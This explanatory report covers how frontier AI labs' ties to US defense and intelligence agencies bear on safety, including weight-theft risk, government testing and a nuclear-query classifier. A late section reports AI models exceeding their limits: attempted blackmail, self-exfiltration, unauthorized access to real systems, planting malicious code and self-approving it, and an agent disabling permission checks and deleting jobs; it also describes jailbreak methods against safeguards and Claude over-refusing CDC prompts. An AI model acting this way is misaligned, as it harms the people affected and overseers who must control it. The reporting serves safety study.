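# How National Security Work Affects Safety at Frontier AI Labs

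## How are frontier AI labs tied to national security agencies?

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2024, American labs have supplied these models to defense and intelligence agencies, and in 2026 several labs agreed to run them on classified military networks. Officials, researchers, members of Congress and lab employees disagree about whether this work makes it easier or harder for the labs' safety staff to keep the models from doing harm.

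Most of the public evidence is American, and much of it dates from Donald Trump's second administration, so a good deal could change under the next president. The customer in most of the disputes is the Department of Defense, which the administration has also called the Department of War since September 2025. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence and defends government networks, comes up almost as often.

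### What a lab can control

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it, and remove its caution through further training. A lab that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet can watch for abuse and cut off customers. It gives up most of that control if it publishes the weights for anyone to download, as developers of open-weight models do. If someone steals a copy, the lab has no control over how that copy is used.

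Labs place layers of restraints on their models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the government, describes those on Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions. Such training can lead a model to refuse requests, including some from legitimate users. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem.

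The safety stack is the set of filters and monitoring that a lab runs alongside the trained model. A typical component is a classifier, a separate program that scores requests or answers for signs of forbidden use and may block them. The usage policy sets out in writing what customers may not do with the model. It depends on customers complying with it, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the one that covered its defense work. The lab's safety team contributes to all of this by testing models for dangerous abilities and behavior, building safeguards and advising on release.

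For government work, a lab may train or configure a separate model variant, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov, run it with fewer filters and write a looser policy for its use. The Department of Defense wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates", according to contract records reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026).

### Four kinds of tie

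In August 2026, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said his agency wanted access to "all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) cautions that "access" could mean using a service the company runs, installing a version inside a government environment, or getting a model for security testing. Labs and agencies have all three kinds of relationship, and a fourth in which the government helps protect the lab.

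A contract for unclassified work resembles any other large business contract. The Department of Defense runs GenAI.mil, a portal where its personnel can use commercial models. Google agreed to put Gemini there in December 2025, and *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported the arrival of xAI's and OpenAI's models on August 31, 2026. OpenAI's product first went through months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

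Classified deployment puts a model on a network open only to people with security clearances. The department grades its computing environments by "impact level". Levels 4 and 5 cover unclassified information, some of it sensitive, and level 6 covers information classified up to secret. Level 7 supports what Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) describes as "highly restricted data". Labs often get onto these networks through an intermediary. According to *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026), Anthropic partnered with the software company Palantir in late 2024 to bring Claude to intelligence and defense agencies on Amazon's cloud. Once a model is running on a classified network, its maker may see very little of how it is used. The district court treated it as undisputed that Anthropic has no direct view of how the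 department uses Claude.

A government agency can test a lab's models without being its customer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the civilian Department of Commerce. It made testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026, NIST, the center's parent agency, announced newer agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluations before release (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that those tests take place in classified environments.

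The NSA gained a larger role in testing a month later. Trump's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out any mandatory license. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that officials finalized the detailed framework in August but had not published it by September 10.

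National security agencies also offer labs help with security. In 2024 an NSA official, Kristina Walter, told The Washington Times (2024) that her team was forming a small number of partnerships with key AI companies. Trump expanded the idea in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs defense, energy and intelligence officials to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. These may include sharing threat intelligence, running joint attack exercises, helping to vet personnel and hardening data centers. The memorandum lists possible forms of help but doesn't show what any lab has received. Some help is public. On September 8, 2026, the NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026) page carried a joint warning that China-based companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale, which means training their own systems on those models' answers.

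One agency can hold several of these roles at once. The NSA judges which models cross the hacking threshold, offers labs protection, and uses models itself. Defense One, citing The New York Times, reports that the agency has been experimenting with Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws, both to test the defenses of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

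Under NSPM-11, agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but they may grant waivers of up to a year for purposes such as testing arrangements or sharing threat intelligence. Breaking Defense interpreted the waiver provision as covering the NSA's use of Mythos while the Department of Defense was removing Anthropic from its own systems.

### How the ties grew

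- 2018: Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Department of Defense program that applies machine learning to drone footage, after employees protested.
- 2024: US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude. In October, Joe Biden's White House issued a memorandum that paired the adoption of AI for national security with safeguards on its use.
- March 2025: The Department of Defense started using Claude Gov.
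- July 14, 2025: The department announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
- February and March 2026: The department broke with Anthropic, which had refused to drop two limits on military use. By the end of March it had deals with OpenAI and xAI for classified networks.
- April 2026: Google signed a classified agreement.
- May 1, 2026: The department published a list of eight companies with agreements for classified networks.
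- June 2026: Trump signed the executive order on testing and NSPM-11, which replaced Biden's memorandum.

Much of what followed stemmed from the July 2025 agreements. In its announcement (CDAO (2025)), the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office capped each award at $200 million, though actual spending can be far lower. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of steps by itself. Albon (2025) noted at the time, in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, that the department did not specify the missions.

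The Intercept sued for the contracts and obtained over 400 pages. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes from warfighting to logistics. The tools now on classified networks are based on those prototypes. Many of the pages are heavily redacted, and the only contract in the set for classified deployment is OpenAI's, so the other labs' terms are harder to judge.

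The eight companies in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* are Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Oracle joined a few hours after the first seven, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). OpenAI, Google and xAI are frontier labs in the full sense, whereas Oracle, for example, mainly provides databases and cloud computing. All eight agreed to deployment at impact levels 6 and 7 for "lawful operational use", a phrase close to the "any lawful use" clause that Anthropic had rejected.

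Although Anthropic was not on the list, the Defense Department took months to move its work off Claude. In September 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said about 90% of the classified work had already been transferred. He also called it a mistake for the department to have been "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

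### Four meanings of "safety"

Two people can disagree about whether defense work makes AI safer simply because they have different dangers in mind.

Theft is the risk that agencies discuss most readily. A thief who copies a model's weights escapes the lab's filters, monitoring and terms of use. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, distinguish the weights, which a company can keep on secured servers, from algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model. That know-how is in code, documents and people's heads, and it can leak in a conversation.

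Outsiders can misuse a model without stealing it. A customer, or someone using a customer's account, can ask it for help with a cyberattack or a weapon. Anthropic kept the first version of Mythos from the public because it feared this kind of misuse.

A model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers did not intend. The risk rises when a model acts on its own with little supervision. Government documents use different terms. NSPM-11 calls for "steerability", defined as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior "to pursue a given set of objectives". A perfectly steerable model could still cause serious harm if it were given bad objectives.

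The remaining risk is that the state itself uses a model harmfully, even though the model works as designed and the use may be legal. Anthropic's two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, are usually seen as responses to this risk. The company argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The second argument is as much about the model as about the customer.

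Official language has moved toward the first two dangers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift from "AI safety", which includes alignment with human values, to "AI security", which includes protection from cyberattack. An official who reports progress on AI security may therefore not be saying anything about misalignment or about what the government does with its own models.

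A single tie between a lab and an agency can reduce one of these dangers while increasing another. Government tests of hacking ability may catch a model that outsiders could abuse. But testing also puts sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems, and the Congressional Research Service warns that this makes those systems a target. Running a model on a sealed network makes it harder to steal, but also harder for the lab's safety team to monitor. A model that rarely refuses requests avoids needlessly blocking cleared analysts, but it also removes one obstacle to misuse by their agency.

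The contract terms that NSPM-11 calls for are perhaps the clearest case. Under them, no company could disable a system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from a supplier shutting off a system in a crisis, but it also means that a lab that discovered misaligned behavior in a deployed model could not release a substantial fix without government approval.

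### The case for closer ties and the case against

The White House makes the main case for integration, and Michael has been its most visible advocate at the Department of Defense. The argument is that a private company cannot defend itself against a foreign intelligence service alone, and that the state can provide threat intelligence, vetting and technical support. Classified testing also lets people with secret knowledge examine dangers that lab staff may not know about. NSPM-11 places responsibility for harmful use with commanders and agency heads, who answer to an elected president, and gives suppliers no veto. Wei and Shu support this last point with a conceptual argument, not an experiment. They argue that a supplier that controls refusals, updates and access can shape what a military is able to do without holding any command, so the state should own those controls. RAND researchers,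 who studied security rules in seven regulated fields, also see a role for government in protecting frontier labs, but they add that overly strict requirements could slow innovation and shut out small firms.

Critics object to the secrecy of this work and the lack of outside checks. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had released "no meaningful information" about contractual guardrails against misuse. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in the institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that independent assessment has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems, and she saw no sign of it in the 2025 awards. EPIC, a privacy group, considers the memorandum's language on civil liberties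 to be lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Mingyan Liu points out in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that, under the testing program, the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. More than 600 Google employees signed a letter against classified work in April 2026, according to Urwin's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* (2026).

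Much of the disagreement is about which danger deserves the most weight. People who most fear Chinese theft will accept considerable secrecy to prevent it, while those who most fear an unaccountable government object to the secrecy itself. Claims about how national security work affects safety are easier to check, such as the claims that help reaches the labs, that tests change releases, and that safety teams lose the ability to monitor their models.

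### Other countries

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, has strong ties to leading labs, which have voluntarily let it test models before release. The arrangement depends on American goodwill. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them, and that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. A senior administration official said this was "because they're American companies". American suppliers also provide military AI to allies. NATO, for example, has acquired the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that grew out of Project Maven.

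The Chinese state has more formal power over its companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organizations to support state intelligence work, so a Chinese lab has little legal room to refuse publicly, as Anthropic did. What Chinese labs supply, and on what terms, is much harder to document than in the United States, where a news outlet can sue for the contracts. The Chinese military also does not rely only on domestic labs. C4ISRNET reported in July 2026 that Chinese military researchers with no tie to OpenAI or Anthropic had used both companies' models to train defense systems.

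## Does government help make model weights harder to steal?

The best argument for closer ties between labs and security agencies concerns the theft of model weights. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the lab's filters and monitoring, and can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. If the most capable thieves work for foreign intelligence services, and no company can keep them out on its own, a lab's safety work depends on government help.

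Theft is also cheap compared with training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has the weights pays only to run the model, a cost RAND put at under half a cent for about 750 words.

### How a thief could get them

RAND listed 38 routes to a model's weights and found that attackers had used the vast majority of them against real targets of some kind. Many begin on a network. An attacker can exploit a flaw in the lab's software, trick an employee into giving up a password, or find a badly configured server. The most valuable flaws are "zero-days", which the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed.

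A foreign service can also bribe or threaten an employee, or get its own candidate hired. It can attack the supply chain by tampering with code or equipment that the lab buys, or by breaking into a vendor that holds the lab's information. Some attacks that require physical access are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

A lab has to defend all of these routes, because securing one doesn't protect the others. Excellent network security won't stop a bribed engineer or protect a second copy of the weights that the lab has left somewhere less secure.

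### RAND's five levels

The RAND team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and described a security level to match each group. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
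| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | An insider threat program, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
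| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated storage, protection equal to that for top secret material, eight independent layers |

The top two levels differ in how much priority a state gives the operation. RAND estimated that the leading states can run fourth-row operations more than 100 times a year. The fifth row covers the handful of operations that matter most to them.

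RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Many others have since repeated this finding. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), for example, uses it to explain why a government might take over AI development altogether.

But RAND's claim covers only the top security level, and it concerns government assistance, not selling models to the armed forces. The experts also disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the second group is right, government help could make theft slower and more expensive, but labs couldn't rely on it to prevent theft.

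### Where the labs stand

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a December 2026 Financial Times report on security reviews of the two companies. According to the summary, two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied their security, said they were "not even fully" at that level. Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to its internal systems.

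Anthropic's own account is not much more reassuring. A security blogger's review of the company's risk report from that summer, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes protections designed to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of zero-days. Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet meet the standard of stopping those attackers. It listed ten controls on its weights, such as requiring two people to approve access and limiting how much data can leave its systems. The public version blacks out caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell how well the controls work.

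There are other signs that lab security needs much improvement. In September 2026, a small Indian firm called Hacktron used Claude to break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). The attempt was part of a bug-hunting program (Rao, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, 2026), and breaking into a company does not necessarily give an attacker access to its model weights. But a foreign intelligence service has far more resources than a small security firm.

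Model weights may also become harder to protect. The August risk report notes that labs are adding computing power from many providers, some with weaker security than others, and that AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defenders can adapt. It adds that as labs check their customers more closely and make it harder to train rival systems on a model's answers, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

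### What a state can add

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who led the earlier RAND study, sets out what the government should do. It argues that competition discourages labs from spending enough on security. A lab bears only part of the harm if someone steals or tampers with its model, and it may fall behind its rivals if it alone accepts the cost and delay. As an example of low ambitions, Nevo cites a Google DeepMind plan that calls for only SL2, a level not meant to stop crime syndicates or insiders, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

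A government could correct this with rules or money, but some kinds of help depend on powers and knowledge that companies don't have. Intelligence agencies can spy on foreign services planning a theft and warn the target, if someone at the lab has clearance to read the warning. The government can also check job applicants against counterintelligence files, which companies can't search. Nevo suggests that the government develop screening for staff with access to sensitive systems, and notes that this may require changes to employment law. Civilian nuclear power offers a precedent for such screening.

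Nevo also wants the NSA, the Central Intelligence Agency and the military's Cyber Command to stage practice attacks on important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical break-ins and borrowed employee credentials. Commercial testers can imitate some of this, but not the most advanced state techniques. The government also has technology for making hardware tamper-resistant, but has been reluctant to share some of it.

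The most expensive part of the proposal is building secure facilities. Nevo argues that no existing facility allows full use of a frontier model while also defending it against a leading state. The proposal is to start with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them, then build full-scale data centers for tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these and operate them with private partners, much as the Department of Energy runs its national laboratories.

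Labs cannot quickly secure model weights against the most capable states. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls and aims for that level of protection by 2028 or 2029. It begins with buildings, hardware and staffing because those take years to plan.

### What US law and agencies provide so far

Congress has mostly used the government's buying power to push for better security. Section 1513 of the annual defense law for fiscal 2026, enacted in December 2025, directs the Department of Defense to write a framework for the physical and digital security of the AI it acquires. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) notes that the framework must cover insider threats, tampering and poisoned training data, and include continuous monitoring and incident reporting. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, adds that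 the department must weigh the cost of each requirement against its benefit. That could rule out some of the most burdensome measures in security levels SL4 and SL5.

The department must then write the framework into its procurement rules and its certification program for contractors, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The government can enforce such terms, but signing them doesn't make a company secure. The law firm Freshfields reports that in 2025 the Justice Department reached a steady series of settlements with companies that had accepted cybersecurity terms in defense contracts without doing enough to comply.

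A companion provision, Section 1512, covers the department's own practices. GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* explains that it called for a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days. It also called for a review of gaps, which the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* reported was due to Congress by August 31, 2026. These provisions may fare better than some of the law's other AI requirements. Lawfare, a national security law publication, considered cybersecurity an area where Congress and the department agree, but doubted that the department would take a safety-minded approach to carrying out a separate framework for assessing models.

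Direct help to labs is harder to assess. The NSA said in December 2026 that foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting" the labs' "models, research, and people" and that it was working with the labs to defend against this. The statement, quoted in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026), did not name the labs or describe the help. Trump's June memorandum doesn't show what help labs have received either, since it lists only what agencies may offer.

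The NSA's most visible help in 2026 was against distillation rather than weight theft. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a warning in September accusing six Chinese firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. A company needs only a model's answers to distill it, so even perfect security for the weights wouldn't prevent it.

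Even if a lab's weights are secure, the methods behind its models can still be stolen. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal them. A rival that learns those methods still has to pay for its own training, so the loss is less immediate than the loss of the weights. But government protection of the weights would preserve less of a lab's lead than it might seem.

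### Does a defense contract protect the whole lab?

A lab typically trains a model on its own or rented computers and then sends a copy to the government. The Department of Defense can require strict security for the network that receives the copy. That security doesn't protect the lab's original, and a thief will go after whichever copy is easier to reach.

Section 1513 could narrow this gap, depending on how the department interprets it. It is meant to bind contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. If "develop" includes training the underlying commercial model, the rules would apply to the lab's main computers. If "develop" covers only adapting a model for government use, a lab could comply by securing one isolated part of its business.

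The record so far suggests that contracts alone do little to make model weights harder to steal. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with the Department of Defense by July 2025, and defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In December 2026, the two companies were still at or just below SL3. They might have been even less secure without government work, though nobody can observe that alternative. But if defense contracts quickly brought labs up to the standard needed against foreign states, these two should have been among the first to reach it.

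### More copies and a bigger target

Government work may also make theft easier by creating more copies of the weights. When another organization runs a model on its own premises, RAND treats that as a separate environment to protect, and the government is adding such environments. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), the same defense law that tightens security also directs intelligence agencies to evaluate commercial AI tools in classified settings.

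How much risk an extra copy adds depends on where it is kept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thief has a 10% chance each year of stealing the lab's copy and a separate 1% chance of stealing the government's. The chance of losing at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.99), or 10.9%, up from 10% before the government had a copy. If government advice then cut the lab's risk from 10% to 9%, the total would fall to 9.9%, so the partnership would have made theft slightly less likely overall. If the government's copy were instead as exposed as the lab's original one, the total would be 19%, and modest advice wouldn't come close to offsetting the increase.

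So the objection about copies is weak for a well-protected classified network and much stronger for a loose collection of contractors and cloud systems. Even classified networks are not entirely safe. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organizations that spent heavily on security and still suffered severe breaches.

A lab may also become a more tempting target once its model is part of a country's defenses. A foreign service that steals the model could study it for weaknesses or learn what its adversary's analysts can do with it. In RAND's terms, the lab might move from the many targets a state attacks routinely to the few it attacks with all its resources. The size of this effect is hard to tell because frontier models are valuable enough to attract spies anyway. A defense contract adds little of this danger for a lab that is already among those few.

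### When the model is the insider

Security programs are usually designed to stop human thieves. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that a misaligned model on a secure network poses the same kind of threat as a human insider. US policy defines an insider threat by authorized access and harm to national security, even if the harm is unintentional. A model that can read classified files and act on its own could meet both conditions. But most of the government's rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so insider-threat programs may not cover such a model.

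In laboratory tests, models have leaked information to outsiders, attempted blackmail, sabotaged tasks and tried to steal their own weights by copying them to another machine. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that behavior in contrived tests doesn't necessarily carry over to real use.

Events in 2026 made the concern less hypothetical. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and an outside company's misconfigured test environment gave them internet access. In a separate British government test, the AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real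 targets online, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. In one, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used a second account to approve its own change. This is a supply chain attack, one of the routes on RAND's list.

These models had unusual freedom, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a normal deployment would go wrong. They are better evidence of how reliably labs can detect misalignment. Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

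In another incident, this one inside Anthropic, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Nobody was monitoring the agents, and staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this.

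Some protections against human thieves should also work against a misbehaving model. Limiting how much data can leave a network makes it harder for either a spy or the model itself to copy out a very large file. Isolating the network also gives the model fewer places to go, but it does not stop the model from damaging the systems it is supposed to use. For that, Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously and revoking their access when something goes wrong. The government has long done this with people, but applying it to models will also take technical knowledge held mostly by the labs.

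### Could labs get the help without the contracts?

Most of the help on Nevo's list doesn't depend on a lab selling anything to the armed forces. Nevo expects companies could adopt many of the tools directly, and proposes that civilian bodies such as the Department of Energy and CAISI handle several of the tasks. The warning about Chinese distillation was public, so any lab could use it. Trump's memorandum also partly separates security help from government contracts, since it lets agencies keep sharing threat intelligence with a company whose contracts they would otherwise have to end.

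Labs can also improve security on their own. Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026, partly to do so. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs could do much more and that the government should require it. A security law for every frontier lab would cover labs that do no defense work, and would apply to the original weights as well as the government's copy.

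A lab that accepts the NSA's help may find it hard to keep the agency at a distance, since the NSA also evaluates and uses models. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) likened the NSA's dealings with the labs to a secret regulatory regime. The agency denied that it was slowing AI advances. Whoever is right, a lab that relies on the NSA for warnings about spies has a reason to avoid quarreling with the agency over its use of the lab's models.

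## What do security clearances and government testing add to safety work?

A lab needs employees with security clearances to receive the government's classified warnings about spies. Clearances also matter to safety teams because a few of the dangers they test for depend on classified information.

### Two kinds of clearance

A personal clearance is a government's decision to trust someone with classified information up to a certain level, such as secret or top secret. It follows a background investigation, and in the United States it generally goes only to citizens. To see particular information at that level, the holder must also have a "need to know", meaning a task that requires it.

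A facility clearance makes a company eligible for classified work after the government has reviewed its ownership, foreign ties and senior managers. An agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, must sponsor the company for work that requires access to classified information. Lab employees normally get personal clearances through their employer, so the company's clearance comes first.

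Security clearances and government testing let a safety researcher read a classified threat report, discuss a secret test result with the agency that produced it, or help officials run a model in a secure room. OpenAI has said that cleared safety researchers will stay involved in its classified work. But cleared researchers can't pass on what they learn to uncleared colleagues, and a clearance doesn't entitle them to monitor how a customer uses the model.

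According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Department of Defense's counterintelligence and security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, which let the company support classified projects. In about the same length of time, government testers went from working on Claude 3 Sonnet to working on Claude Opus 4.1. So a lab that waits until its models look dangerous before seeking a clearance may get it several models too late.

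Even with the clearance, Anthropic can't see the risk scores that Claude Gov records for the department's prompts.

### Why nuclear weapons need secret testers

If a model gives a confident answer to a question about nuclear weapons design, the lab's staff can't tell whether it is a real step toward a bomb or plausible nonsense, because the correct answer is secret. They can't write an answer key for a test either, since the key would also be secret. American law protects weapons design information no matter who works it out, so a lab could in principle create secret information by getting a good answer from its own model.

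Testing for other dangers depends less on secret information. Much of the biology that could help someone make a weapon is in published research, so outside scientists can judge a model's answers. A tester can check whether a cyberattack works by running it against a practice system. Secret information still helps, for example by showing which techniques foreign states already have, but a lab can learn a good deal without it.

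### How Anthropic and the NNSA built a classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the American nuclear arsenal. In April 2024, it began testing whether Claude 3 Sonnet would give away dangerous nuclear information. This was a form of red teaming, in which experts try to make a system fail. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the pilot program also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet and would run through February 2025. Anthropic believed the pilot was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

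After a year of red teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic started building a defense, which Anthropic described in 2025. The NNSA listed signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level low enough to share with Anthropic's team. Anthropic's policy and safeguards staff turned the list into a classifier that scores conversations in real time.

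The NNSA and Anthropic tested the classifier on artificial data because the agency couldn't share its secrets and the company couldn't share its users' private conversations. Anthropic used examples from the NNSA to generate harmful and benign prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked that the scores matched the right labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

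In this preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

Those figures suggest that the test had too few benign prompts to reliably detect a low false-positive rate. If the classifier's only errors were the 5.2% of weapons queries it missed, and errors made up 3.8% of all labels, then weapons queries were about 73% of the test set. In a set of 300, that leaves only about 80 benign prompts. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of benign conversations would still make no errors on 80 of them almost half the time.

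A 1% error rate would matter a lot in real use because dangerous requests are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 nuclear conversations were dangerous, the classifier would catch about 95 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

The classifier produced some false alarms once Anthropic ran it on a share of real traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East, it flagged some conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic said the classifier performed well on real conversations but gave no detection or error rate for them. Its account also omits what the year of red teaming revealed about Claude's knowledge of weapons.

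This is still the best public example of secret knowledge improving a safeguard on a commercial product, and other labs can benefit, since Anthropic planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But the people who used the secret knowledge were mostly government staff. The lab supplied a model for the secure environment and received a list its own staff could use. So the case supports government testing more than it supports giving clearances to many lab researchers.

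### What the civilian institutes receive and find

CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain, both civilian bodies, do much of the other government testing. CAISI's original agreements gave it access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models not yet available to the public, according to NIST. Developers frequently give it models with safeguards reduced or removed, because refusals may prevent testers from seeing what a model can do for someone who gets around them.

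Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes such access in detail. The company gave both institutes versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with safeguards it hadn't yet deployed. Testers also received internal documents on known weaknesses and could see the classifiers' scores while testing. Anthropic and the institutes were in touch daily at critical times.

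The testers concentrated on Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's restraints. They beat early versions by planting misleading context and disguising harmful requests, and they built a system that automatically improved its own attacks. One of their jailbreaks worked so broadly that Anthropic redesigned the safeguard's architecture instead of patching the flaw.

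Anthropic has an interest in making these partnerships look good, but it also admitted specific failures and described what it changed in response. The findings are mostly about misuse by outsiders and provide much less evidence about misalignment, although the British institute's hacking tests in 2026 did catch models taking unauthorized actions against real targets.

The agreements are voluntary, and neither institute has the legal power to stop a release. A lab can choose to delay a release until it has fixed the problems testers found. Anthropic's account describes fixes made before and after launch, but no launch postponed because of a test.

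### Briefings on Mythos

A lab can also warn officials about a model without handing it over for testing. Anthropic announced its first Mythos model on April 7, 2026, along with Project Glasswing, a program to use it for defensive cybersecurity. According to the district court, Anthropic briefed senior officials from several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use Mythos, and later gave government partners access. On April 17, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials.

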